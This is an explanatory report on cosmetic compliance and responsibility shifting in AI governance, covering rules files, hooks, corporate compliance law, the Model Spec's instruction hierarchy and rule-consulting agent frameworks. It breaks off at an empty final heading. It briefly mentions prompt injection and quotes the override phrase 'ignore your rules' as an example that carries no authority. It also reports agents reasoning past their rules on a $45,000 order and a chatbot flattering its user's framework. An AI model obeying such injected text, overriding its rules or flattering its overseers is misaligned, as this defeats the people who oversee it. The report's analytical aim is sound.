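# Cosmetic compliance in AI governance frameworks, from user-written prompt rules to vendor products

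## What AI governance frameworks are and what makes compliance cosmetic

An AI governance framework is a set of written rules, with any supporting software, procedures and records, by which a person or an organisation tries to control how an AI system behaves and to settle who answers for it. It can be as small as a page of text that one user pastes into a chatbot, or as large as a set of many documents that a company may pay one firm to write and another to audit. Whatever its size, a framework can change what the AI does, or it can leave the AI as it was and mainly move responsibility from one party to another, and the two can look alike from outside. Scholars of corporate law met this problem earlier in the compliance programmes of large companies, and the term "cosmetic compliance" comes from their literature.

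Most of the AI systems in this report run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. Further training makes the model answer questions and follow instructions. A business that builds a product on one usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. An AI agent is a language model that other software has connected to tools, so its output can run a command, change a file or book an appointment.

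Programmers who work with coding agents keep their standing instructions in a rules file, a text file in the project folder that the agent reads. Two common names are CLAUDE.md, for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and AGENTS.md, an open format that works with many agents. According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, and OpenAI's main repository alone contains 88 such files. The sample file on the site covers routine matters, such as how to run the tests and how to title a proposed change. Kearns (2026) points out in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the format has no mandatory sections or fixed schema. An author can therefore write "never touch patient records" on the line below "use single quotes", and the agent receives both as the same kind of instruction.

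Any such file is given to a model that its developer has already trained towards certain conduct. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), for instance, organises the company's wishes for its models around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The model would therefore do some of what a framework demands anyway.

### Where a rule can act

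A rule can be text that the model reads, code that checks or blocks the model, or paperwork about the organisation that uses the model.

A written rule influences a model's answer by making some continuations more likely and others less, but nothing afterwards checks the answer against the rule. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code describes rules files as "context, not enforced configuration". It recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence (the measured share of cases in which a model does what a written rule says), and warns that when two instructions contradict each other the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) adds that the model will obey a written prohibition most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection (a hostile instruction hidden in material the agent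 reads). It calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for anything that must never happen. It gives no failure rate, but Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how often its own product disobeys.

A prompt-level framework is a set of governance rules that acts only as text. Authors often give it a grander name, such as governance stack, layer or kernel.

Code outside the model can also enforce rules. An external check compares the model's output or actions with a rule, and a gate is an external check that blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect. In Claude Code, a programmer can build a gate from a "hook", a script that runs at a set moment. Before each tool use, the surrounding software passes the details of the intended action to the script. If the script ends with exit code 2, the software blocks the action, whatever the model has written. A gate can still miss actions its author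 didn't foresee. For example, a script that blocks one command for deleting files will let through another command that deletes the same files. Of the five types of hook that Anthropic lists, three run fixed code and two ask a language model to decide, which brings back the uncertainty that the gate was supposed to remove.

Companies can easily assume that a model will obey any rule it is made to read. Anthropic lets an organisation place a CLAUDE.md file on every developer's machine. Developers' own settings cannot exclude the file, although a session started with all rules files switched off will skip it. *Steering Claude Code* suggests this arrangement for security policies and compliance requirements. The manual, however, tells administrators to use the file for guidance and to enforce rules through the software's settings. In *ChatGPT Business*, a request on OpenAI's forum, a user asks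 on behalf of security and compliance teams for a baseline prompt that would apply to every conversation in a company's workspace and take priority over employees' own instructions. The user complains that the existing personal instructions are "not enforceable". A central prompt would ensure that the model receives the company's rules, but the model might still not follow them.

Paperwork, which includes policies, risk registers, training records and certificates, is furthest from the model. Vendors sell compliance products, which are software or services to document, monitor or certify that an organisation or its AI meets a rule or standard. The best-known standard of this kind for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an "AI management system", which is what the international standards body ISO calls the procedures an organisation uses to run and keep improving its handling of AI. Paperwork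 can change what a model does only through people. For example, a manager who has to write down who reviews the chatbot's answers may discover that nobody does, and appoint someone.

### A clinic's appointment assistant

Suppose a clinic puts a language model on its website to book appointments and gives it five rules. Replies may not exceed 100 words. The assistant must state that it is an AI. It may not advise on medicine doses. It must hand the conversation to a nurse when a patient mentions symptoms. It should be candid about what it does not know.

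These rules are of four kinds. The word limit is a countable rule, which anyone can check from the output. The AI statement is an added-step rule, which requires something extra, such as a disclosure or a test run. The ban on dosage advice and the handover are restraint rules, which require the model to stop, refuse or pass the matter to a person. Candour is a dispositional rule, which governs manner or attitude, like "do not flatter". The kinds can overlap. If the clinic fixes the wording of the AI statement, a program can search for it, so the rule is also countable. An added step differs from a restraint in how it affects the patient's request. The assistant can say it is an AI and still give the patient everything she asked for, but if it follows the dosage rule, it won't tell her how many tablets to take.

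The clinic can give each rule any of three forms.

| Rule | Kind | As prompt text | As code | As a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply limit | Countable | "Use at most 100 words per reply." | Count the words and send an overlong reply back for shortening | The clinic has a policy on clear communication |
| AI statement | Added-step | "Tell the patient at the start that you are an AI." | Attach a fixed sentence to the first reply | The clinic has a policy on transparency |
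| No dosage advice | Restraint | "Never advise on doses of medicine." | Hold back any reply in which a quantity stands next to the name of a drug | The clinic has assessed the risk of medical advice |
| Handover | Restraint | "If the patient mentions symptoms, pass the conversation to a nurse." | Search the patient's message for symptom words and route it to a nurse | The clinic has named a nurse who is responsible for handovers |
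| Candour | Dispositional | "Be open about what you do not know." | No direct test; a second model can grade the replies | The clinic trains its staff on the limits of AI |

The prompt text takes five minutes to write, and all five rules are equally easy to include. Some are harder than others to enforce in code. Software can count words exactly, and it can add the AI statement itself without relying on the model. The dosage filter is less accurate. It catches "400 mg of ibuprofen" but misses "take two more of those", and it also blocks a harmless reminder to bring the 400 mg packet. A list of symptom words similarly misses a patient who writes that she feels funny.

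The clinic can't measure candour by counting something in the replies. It can have a second language model grade them, though that model also makes errors, or it can replace the broad rule with a narrower one, such as "if the booking system returns no free slot, tell the patient so". Anthropic's manual recommends this kind of rewriting, with "Use 2-space indentation" in place of "Format code properly", because someone can verify the specific instruction. But a narrower rule covers fewer situations, so an assistant can follow the rule about free slots and still bluff about parking.

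Every entry in the certificate column could be true on a day when the assistant tells a patient to double her tablets, because the entries describe the clinic.

### Cosmetic compliance and responsibility shifting

Some American laws reduce a company's liability when it can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argues that firms can easily mimic the signs of such a programme, while courts struggle to tell whether it works. Cosmetic compliance, in this sense, means adopting the visible structures of compliance and gaining credit for them without reducing the conduct they exist to prevent. A useless framework that earns nobody any credit is not cosmetic under this definition, nor is an effective one that its owner advertises heavily.

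Whether compliance is cosmetic depends on the difference between how an assistant behaves with a rule and how it behaves without it. Cosmetic compliance doesn't require bad faith. Krawiec grants that most corporate managers are sincere about preventing violations, and a sincere author can still produce a framework that does nothing. High adherence doesn't show that a rule has an effect either. If the clinic's assistant never wrote more than 80 words before the 100-word limit was introduced, it will keep to the limit every time, but the limit will have changed nothing.

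Responsibility shifting is moving blame, legal liability or the duty to monitor from one party to another without lowering the risk. The last condition matters because moving a duty is often sensible. For example, the handover rule sends symptoms to a nurse because the booking assistant cannot assess them. This becomes responsibility shifting if the clinic sends the nurse 300 conversations a day, gives her no time to read them, and blames her for the one she missed.

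Cosmetic compliance and a shift of responsibility often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, the clinic might write its five rules into the system prompt and win patients' trust by advertising a "safety-governed assistant", but get the same replies as before. If it still answers for every mistake and watches for the next one, its compliance is cosmetic but it has not shifted responsibility. Alternatively, it might write no rules and add a line to its terms of use that requires patients to check everything with a pharmacist. If few patients do, the clinic has shifted the duty to watch for mistakes without reducing the risk, but nobody has pretended that the assistant improved. Both happen when the clinic buys a certificate, leaves the assistant unchanged and, after an injury, points to the certificate and the vendor. A clinic that installs a working dosage filter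 and stays answerable for whatever gets past it has done neither.

### Who writes frameworks

Many prompt-level frameworks come from individuals with no product to sell. *Proposal*, an undated post on Google's forum for AI developers, sketches a "Default Kernel" of hard constraints: truth comes before tone or comfort, the model refuses or asks for clarification when it lacks information, and no confident answer may rest on an unvalidated assumption. A "Context Contract Stack" stores the user's goals and limits between sessions, and a "Living Description Layer" displays what the system currently treats as true.

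The vocabulary comes from systems engineering, where an operating system's kernel is code that can refuse what a program requests. The post claims a similar power for the Default Kernel, which is supposed to enforce its constraints whatever model runs underneath. But it does not explain what would detect an unvalidated assumption, or what would stop an answer that rests on one. Until somebody builds such a check, the Default Kernel can reach the model only as text. Its constraints are dispositional and restraint rules, the kinds for which the clinic's code was weakest. The post does present the kernel as a prototype and asks for criticism, including advice on how to resolve conflicts between rules, with a kernel-level veto as one candidate.

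*Control Plane Personalization Profile (Pixel+Pr0x1)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, deliberately uses text files instead of code to configure ChatGPT. Its author promises auditability and less "drift" (the assistant's gradual departure from the user's setup). The audits are themselves written commands that have the assistant report on its own drift. The author also quotes the assistant's verdict on the project, that "the level of rigor looks unusual". Some of the credit for the framework therefore came from the system it was meant to govern, whereas in Krawiec's cases credit comes from courts and markets. A sceptical reply suggested that ChatGPT was being sycophantic and supplying an illusion.

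Packages for professional programmers tend to mix text with code. One of them, govkit, installs with a single command and copies rules for the agent, documents on the project's intended architecture and configurations for automatic checks into a project folder. The written rules cover more than the code enforces. For one type of web project, they forbid all direct access to a database, while a checking command enforces only "the statically detectable parts" of the ban, meaning those a program can find without running the project. At the lowest level of the package's older installer, a team commits itself to the statement "Our AI agents follow our architecture contracts", but the command that validates compliance has nothing to examine at that level and returns a success code. Other checks, which run when somebody submits code, do test the boundaries between modules. Govkit's developers warn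 that an installed file "does not prove that a control ran", and a separate reporting command marks any unmeasured quality as inconclusive rather than passing.

Sceptics hold that AI governance frameworks mainly shift responsibility, because the visible parts take little effort to produce and are hard for an outsider to test. Defenders of prompt-level frameworks answer that language models follow instructions, so written rules do change what a model does, if imperfectly. Advocates of enforcement hold that any rule that matters belongs in code outside the model, so that it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

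## The case that frameworks mainly shift responsibility

American legal scholars developed the sceptics' argument about twenty years before anyone wrote a system prompt. They wanted to explain why companies kept paying for codes of conduct, training days and hotlines despite little evidence that these reduced misconduct. Their explanation was that the laws are vague, advisers earn a living by interpreting them, and courts have trouble telling a working procedure from a cosmetic one.

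### How a gesture becomes a legal defence

Krawiec draws on the economics of contracts to describe law as an incomplete contract, whose meaning interested parties keep negotiating after the law has passed. People who sign a contract cannot foresee every event, so they leave some terms open. Other terms depend on facts that both sides can observe but neither can prove to a court, such as how hard somebody tried. Both kinds of gap give each side a chance to settle the matter later in its own favour. Legislators face the same limits, and they sometimes leave a law vague on purpose because the question is politically contested.

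She divides the process into four phases but warns that they overlap. First, legislators enact a law with gaps. Lawyers, consultants and personnel managers then tell companies what it requires, since few executives read statutes. One interpretation spreads through newsletters, conferences and client memos until most of an industry follows it. Finally, courts decide whether this practice satisfies the law. Because they have little time or expertise for this, they often compare a company with its competitors instead of asking what the practice achieves.

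Most of the damage happens in the second phase. An adviser earns more if the legal risk looks large and she sells the remedy. Krawiec cites research on articles about wrongful dismissal, one of which warned managers of an "explosion" of lawsuits, while a RAND study put the annual cost of jury trials at $2.56 per worker. The advisers may have believed their warnings, since people tend to read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them. Managers want to change as little as possible, so they resist an interpretation of discrimination law that requires them to hire differently and accept one that requires a training day. The training day suits both groups, so they agree on it quickly, and the employees the law was supposed to protect have little say.

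Krawiec's main example is the internal grievance procedure. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), the sociologists Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger examined the advice to employers in personnel, management and legal journals over the next 25 years. Writers in these journals promised that a grievance procedure would keep complaints out of court and protect the employer in any case that got there. Neither promise had much basis. In almost all discrimination cases of the period, the employer was liable whatever procedures it had, and employers had raised the defence in only thirteen cases before 1986.

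Employers adopted the procedures anyway. Then, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court suggested that a well-designed procedure might help an employer accused of tolerating harassment. Edelman and her colleagues found 116 later cases in which employers tried this defence. The court accepted that a good procedure could protect an employer in 91% of them, and the procedure did protect the employer in 36%. The Supreme Court formally recognised the defence in 1998. On this account, the journals' initially wrong advice became correct because so many employers followed it.

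Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations subject to a law help shape what courts take it to require. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe how a procedure becomes a symbol of compliance inside organisations before it influences judges. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* reports a statistical analysis of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the 1964 Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fair treatment from the existence of a procedure without examining it. That result fits the theory but doesn't establish causation, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might cite the procedure to fill out the opinion.

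The history shows that employers gained a legal defence before anyone knew whether grievance procedures worked. It doesn't prove that the procedures are useless, since, as Krawiec points out, researchers can count complaints of discrimination but not discrimination itself.

### What a useless programme is worth

A small model shows why a company might buy a programme that does nothing. Suppose that a company has a 10% chance of committing a violation in a given year, that the penalty is $10 million, and that courts halve the penalty for any company with a compliance programme. (A cut of that size is realistic, since the US sentencing guidelines can reduce a fine by up to 60% on this ground.)

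| Company's choice | Chance of violation | Penalty | Expected penalty | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10% | $10 million | $1,000,000 | None |
| Cosmetic programme | 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Effective programme | 6% | $5 million | $300,000 | $700,000 |

The cosmetic programme prevents no violations but is still worth up to $500,000 a year to a company. The effective programme saves the company only $200,000 more, so if it costs $300,000 more to run, a company that considers only its own finances will choose the cosmetic one. Yet if the $10 million penalty equals the harm from a violation, the effective programme would have prevented $400,000 of expected harm, more than its extra cost.

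The discount causes this result. Without it, a company that cut its risk from 10% to 6% would save the full $400,000. In general, let *p* be the chance of a violation without prevention, *q* the chance with it, *F* the penalty and *d* the discount. The cosmetic programme is worth *pdF*, and real prevention adds (*p* − *q*)(1 − *d*)*F*. A larger discount makes the cosmetic programme worth more and reduces what real prevention adds.

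The outcome would change if courts could recognise cosmetic programmes. Suppose they detect 40% of them and impose the full penalty in those cases, while an effective programme always earns its discount. The expected penalty with a cosmetic programme rises to $700,000, so an effective programme saves $400,000 more than a cosmetic one, the same difference as with no discount. In this example, courts therefore have to be right fairly often, though not always, and Krawiec doubts that they have the information to do so.

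The table is also based on the assumption that a company with a cosmetic programme is as careful as it was before. Laufer's *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) argues that it may be less careful. He compares compliance to insurance. A company buys the minimum that will shift liability from itself to its employees, and then suffers from moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take fewer precautions. In the model, suppose the company could save $150,000 by supervising its staff less, but this would raise the chance of a violation from 10% to 12%. Without a programme, the extra risk would cost it $200,000 in expected penalties, so it keeps the supervisors. With a cosmetic programme, the extra risk would cost $100,000, so it dismisses them.

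In Laufer's account, senior managers press for results and avoid learning how their subordinates achieve them. After hearings on price-fixing among makers of electrical equipment, Senator Estes Kefauver complained that executives "wink" at crimes "going on right under their noses". When an investigation starts, the company can shift the blame by pointing to its code of conduct and helping prosecutors build a case against a "wayward" employee.

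Laufer concludes that some compliance programmes increase misconduct, but his classification of companies supports a weaker claim. He expects the most misconduct where managers tolerate it and spend little on compliance, a moderate amount where they tolerate it and spend a lot, and little where they don't tolerate it, whatever they spend. If that is right, managers' attitudes matter more than the programme, but a programme still reduces misconduct where managers tolerate it.

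One remedy is strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' violations regardless of its precautions, so a cosmetic programme would not reduce its liability. Two other legal scholars, Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, object that a company that investigates itself produces the evidence for its own punishment, and so may prefer not to investigate. Krawiec replies in *Organizational Misconduct* (2005) that courts can reduce the penalty after the fact, but only for a company that shows that its programme uncovered useful information and that it used the information to punish those responsible.

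### From corporate programmes to AI

Rules for AI have gaps too, and the easiest way to fill one may be to produce something that looks like an answer. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, for example, calls for measures that let organisations interpret the output of high-risk AI systems. A vendor might meet it by having an AI agent explain its own decisions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) dismisses such explanations as a "post-hoc mirage" because the agent composes them after the decision. It recommends that regulators rely instead on records that the surrounding software makes at the time of the decision. However, an explanation in fluent English is easier to sell than a log file, and easier for a busy official to read.

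The same paper recommends strict liability for firms that use agents, so that no firm can avoid liability by pointing to an agent's apparent reasoning. Arlen and Kraakman's objection also applies here, because a firm that must pay for whatever its logs reveal has a reason to keep fewer logs. A legal duty to keep logs would resolve this objection only if someone checked that firms complied.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. An employee may never open the company's code of conduct, but the software puts a system prompt into the AI model's input in every conversation. Real prevention may therefore cost almost nothing: if one sentence in a prompt cut a clinic's risk from 10% to 6%, the clinic would spend five minutes on it to save $200,000. The economic model predicts cosmetic compliance only where effective measures cost appreciably more than ineffective ones, which is more likely for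 gates, testing and nurses' time than for wording.

An AI system is also easier to test than a company. A clinic can send the same thousand messages to its assistant with and without a rule and compare the replies, but a company can't repeat a year without its code of conduct to see whether more employees take bribes. This weakens Krawiec's premise that outsiders cannot tell whether a structure works. The problem remains, though, because somebody has to pay for the test, a vendor with a useless product has no reason to offer one, and a thousand messages will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand. Still, a judge or customer who accepts an untested AI framework has less excuse than a judge who accepted an untested grievance procedure.

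The penalty model also explains little about the frameworks that individuals write for themselves. The person who wrote the "Default Kernel" on Google's forum had no fine to reduce. If such a framework is cosmetic, its writer must gain something else from it, such as other users' admiration or peace of mind.

### Who ends up responsible

In Laufer's account, a company can pass the blame to an employee, and a court can send the employee to prison. A court cannot imprison a language model, so when one fails, responsibility has to fall on some person or organisation. Sceptics worry that it falls on whoever is least able to refuse it.

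A vendor can pass responsibility to the customer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, describes AI providers that disclaim harm "downstream" and rely on the customer's staff to catch errors. Some of this is reasonable. A clinic, unlike its vendor, knows its patients, so it should decide which symptoms need a nurse. But the clinic can't retrain the model, so if the vendor disclaims errors that only retraining would fix, it gives the clinic a duty the clinic can't carry out. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) lists vendors and consultancies, along with AI, among the contributors that blur responsibility inside public bodies. It proposes that the public body name a person who answers for each outcome.

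Often that person is the one who was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents with automated systems and found that people blamed operators who had had limited control over what happened. She took the name from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

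*Unsafe at any AUC* repeats Elish's argument about Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. She traces the accident mainly to the way the pilots and the automation worked together, which no certificate covered. The autopilot was certified and had not malfunctioned in any sense that its certification recognised, which left the pilots as the only component that could have failed. Even an accurate certificate can therefore shift blame towards a person, because it rules out one possible cause and leaves the others.

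The same pattern can easily occur in a hospital or clinic. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category that they had no means of checking. The clinic's nurse with 300 conversations a day is in a similar position, since she would have only 96 seconds for each even if she did nothing else for eight hours. *A Moral Agency Framework* offers a useful test, which is whether people who answer for an outcome have the freedom to decide as well as a reason to fear punishment, because people in a moral crumple zone have only the fear. The nurse's role is a real safeguard if she can slow the assistant down or switch it off when she falls behind, but if she can only click "approve", it mainly gives the clinic somebody to blame.

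Responsibility can also move from a watchful user to a document. This is another case of moral hazard, but it can occur without a court or penalty if a user relaxes because the rules are in place. Suppose the clinic's assistant makes ten harmful mistakes a week, and the manager, who reads the transcripts every evening, catches six in time, so four reach patients. The clinic then installs a framework that reduces the mistakes to seven, and the manager, reassured, stops reading the transcripts. All seven mistakes now reach patients, who are worse off even though the framework improved the assistant and so was not cosmetic.

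How often AI frameworks make users less careful is an open question, and the argument that they do rests largely on how insured people behave in other settings. The effect is most plausible when the framework seems to do the monitoring itself. The ChatGPT profile described earlier had the assistant audit its own drift, which makes it easy for a user to read the audit instead of the answers.

### Whether symbols gain substance

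The main reply to the sceptics is that a compliance structure that starts out empty can gain substance. Krawiec describes this view in order to oppose it, but several of the scholars she discusses hold some version of it. The law professor Susan Sturm studied programmes against workplace discrimination at Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot. She concluded that subtle forms of discrimination differ so much between workplaces that solutions have to come from inside each one. She sees the gaps in the law as useful because they leave employers room to experiment. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who want companies to write and enforce many of their own rules, hope that taking part in regulation will "modify the deliberative habits" of those involved. A manager who joins an ethics committee for appearances may come to care about its work.

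Michael Dorf argues that courts should monitor how well employers monitor themselves. *Meritor* shows how this could work. The bank had a grievance procedure, but it apparently required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The Supreme Court did not accept the procedure as a defence, which gave every employer with a similar one a reason to let employees complain to someone else.

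Grievance procedures also seem to have gained some substance without a court's help. Internal complaints rose where employers had such procedures, and Krawiec thinks this was probably because having a grievance officer made employees more willing to speak. Even if an employer appointed the officer for show, the officer then had real complaints to deal with. But Krawiec also cites surveys in which only 2% to 15% of sexually harassed people used their employer's official procedure. She doubts that Sturm's three companies are typical, and Sturm warned that lower courts might approve ineffective procedures without examining them. The reply therefore shows that symbols can gain substance, but not that they usually do.

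In these examples, people made the formal structure work, such as an officer who received complaints or a judge who read the procedure. That is a reason to prefer AI frameworks that give somebody a job. If the clinic names a nurse for handovers, she can tell the manager that 300 a day is too many, and the manager can change the assistant. A system prompt gives nobody that role. Its writers can still improve it by adding a line whenever the assistant makes a mistake, and after a year they will have a fair record of what went wrong. But the added lines prevent further mistakes only to the extent that the model follows them.

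## The case that written rules change what models do

People who write prompt-level frameworks reply that models do follow most of the instructions they are given. A language model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the clinic's software sends it the whole system prompt again each time a patient sends a message. The dosage rule is part of the input for the patient's hundredth message, just as it was for her first. If the assistant fails to treat "I feel funny" as a symptom, the manager can add those words to the handover rule without a programmer's help or retraining the model, and the prompt will include them in every later conversation.

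A written rule can also cover cases that its author didn't foresee. The clinic's dosage filter misses "take two more of those", but a model given the rule "never advise on doses" has a fair chance of classing that sentence as dosage advice, because its training text contained many ways of saying the same thing. OpenAI encourages this in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the October 2026 revision with the previous version and notes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and a new line against getting round a prohibition by delegation or indirect action.

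### How OpenAI ranks instructions

These advantages matter little if a patient can cancel the clinic's rules by asking. The model receives the rules and the patient's message together as text, so it needs a way to tell which has priority. In OpenAI's format, the surrounding software labels each message with its source, and the model cannot change the label. OpenAI has further trained its models on conversations in this format, and it uses the Model Spec as a target for training and evaluation. A developer can teach a model to prioritize instructions by training it on conversations in which they conflict and reinforcing replies that follow the higher-ranked instruction.

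OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" by the revision. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists the levels below, from highest to lowest.

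| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | No help with building weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in its own messages | Extra safeguards for a patient under 18 |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | "Never advise on doses of medicine." |
| User | The person in the conversation | "How many tablets should I take?" |
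| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | The usual tone of a reply |
| No authority | Quoted text, files and the output of tools | A pasted email containing "ignore your rules" |

OpenAI classes what most people call a system prompt as a developer message, because only OpenAI can write at the system level. The clinic's rules still rank above anything a patient types.

The Spec directs the model to gather every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. In the table's example, the model should ignore the command in the pasted email because quoted text has no authority. The patient's own question has some authority, but less than the clinic's ban, so the model shouldn't give her a number. It also can't infer an exception from her history. KIberblick's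 *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the revised Spec, preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

The same ranking gives less support to frameworks that individuals write for themselves. If a user pastes a "kernel" of rules into an ordinary chat, it has the authority of a user message, whatever rank the user gives it in the text. If the kernel forbids guessing and the user later types "just give me your best guess", the later message overrides the rule and the model should guess. That is reasonable, since people may change their minds, but it means the kernel cannot bind the person who wrote it.

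OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Spec across a set of scenarios and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Adherence to the chain of command improved. These models predate the current GPT-6 series. The percentages cover the whole Spec, including personality and tone, so they don't measure how often a model would break a clinic's dosage rule. The comparison also slightly favors the newer models, because OpenAI judged older models by policies written after their release.

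OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the shortfall. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may produce the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. The last two problems matter most to the author of a framework. OpenAI can train a model on the Spec's own rules, but the clinic's five rules are probably new to the model, so the clinic depends on a general habit of obeying developers extending to unfamiliar instructions.

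### A prompt divided into blocks

Some frameworks organise a prompt's text to help the model, or at least the person who maintains the prompt. In *Natural Language Declarative Prompting (NLD-P)*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026) propose a method for people who work with AI only through ordinary language and cannot build controls in code. They worry mainly about what they call model drift, in which a prompt that used to work begins to produce different results after a developer updates the model. When a prompt mixes the task, the rules and the formatting in one paragraph, the user can't easily tell which part has stopped working.

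NLD-P separates a prompt into four parts. Provenance states the context, such as the assistant's role and the version of the instructions. Constraint logic holds the rules for behaviour and format. Task content states the job. Post-generation evaluation sets conditions for checking and revising the answer, and the author writes these conditions before the model produces anything.

The sample prompt in the paper sets up a proofreader named Evalyn. The first block gives the assistant's name, mode and version. A rule block contains settings such as "tone = formal" and "enforce_clarity = true", and a content block contains instructions to proofread a paragraph and identify ambiguity. The final block adds instructions to flag vague modal verbs and to suggest a correction if a citation departs from APA format.

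No program reads the settings, although they look like software configuration. Kim and colleagues state that the labels are for the author's benefit and that other labels, or none, would work as well, provided that the parts stay separate. The final block is an instruction to the same model rather than an external check, and the model may skip it or apply it badly.

The clinic could convert its prompt in an afternoon. One block would identify the booking assistant, another would hold the five rules, and a third would contain the instruction to book appointments. The last rule might read, "If the reply contains a dose, replace it with an offer to call the nurse." If patients complained that the assistant was too curt, the manager would know where to find the word limit.

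### Consulting the rules before each action

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious proposal that an agent should compare each consequential action with its rules before acting, as a careful employee would. They draw on research that found people comply more reliably with rules they have internalized than with rules enforced from outside, and they expect the same of agents.

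The procedure has four stages. The agent first identifies the action it intends to take. It then retrieves the rules that apply and writes out its reasoning about whether they permit the action. Finally, it chooses to proceed, to correct itself and repeat the procedure, or to escalate the decision to a person. It should escalate when a rule forbids the action outright, the action is irreversible, or it can't tell whether the action is allowed.

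The rules come in four layers. Global rules apply to every agent, workflow rules to one business process, and agent rules to a single role. Situational rules apply only while some condition holds, such as a security incident. An action must satisfy all the layers, and if they conflict, the higher layer takes precedence.

A server stores the rules, and before each call to the model an ordinary program selects the relevant ones and adds them to the system prompt, along with a fixed instruction to follow the procedure. A manager can therefore change a rule without rebuilding the agent. The server also logs the agent's written reasoning. But the model itself decides whether an action complies, so the rules still influence it only as text in the prompt.

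Bandara and colleagues also recommend giving a reason with each rule, preferring "do this" to "don't do that", and being specific. For example, they say a ban on sending user data outside the company should mention privacy and the law. The advice is plausible, but they support it with research on people and on model training, and did not compare differently worded rules themselves.

The team tested the framework on one system, Flowr, which automates supermarket supply chains. Its agents forecast demand, order stock, deal with suppliers and replenish inventory. Seven rules governed the agents, including that they needed human confirmation for irreversible actions and human approval for orders above $10,000, and that they could contact only suppliers in a verified registry. During a supply disruption, a person had to review any change of supplier. The team ran four scenarios ten times each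 and varied the phrasing of the input.

| Scenario | Correct decision | Correct runs | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 seconds |
| Submit a $45,000 order | Escalate | 9 of 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| Contact an unverified supplier | Self-correct | 9 of 10 | 0.9 seconds |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 | 0.6 seconds |

The agents decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, or 95%, and the procedure added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. All 19 escalations were justified, which Bandara and colleagues emphasise because managers stop reading alerts that are usually false. But the agents missed one of the 20 escalations they should have made, failing to refer a $45,000 order to a manager, which is a more serious kind of error than an unnecessary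 escalation.

In both failures the agent retrieved the right rules, correctly described how its plan conflicted with them, and then reached the wrong conclusion. Bandara and colleagues compare this to people who talk themselves out of their principles. Elsewhere they mention patients with prefrontal cortex damage who can recite a rule but fail to apply it, which is perhaps the closer parallel. They also concede that a language model doesn't internalise rules as people do, because it reads them afresh each time. That concession weakens the argument from psychology, since a rule in a prompt is about as external to the model as a notice on the wall is to an employee.

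The test shows high adherence but can't show how much of it the framework caused. Bandara and colleagues measured the added time against a version without the framework, but they didn't report how often that version made the right decision. Any agent would have proceeded in the first scenario, where there was no reason to stop. It's also hard to tell which layer of rules produced a decision. The global rule already required confirmation for every purchase order, so the $45,000 order didn't test the $10,000 threshold. It arguably covered the change of supplier during the disruption as well.

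Two of their larger claims go beyond the results. They conclude that rules inside an agent's reasoning produce more consistent compliance than external enforcement, but they ran no external check for comparison. They also cite the unverified supplier as a case where the agent applied a rule's purpose beyond its wording. But the wording covered this case, because the rule allowed contact only with suppliers in the registry and this one wasn't in it. The ability to handle unforeseen cases may well be the best argument for written rules, but this experiment didn't test it.

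### Laboratory evidence that instructions matter

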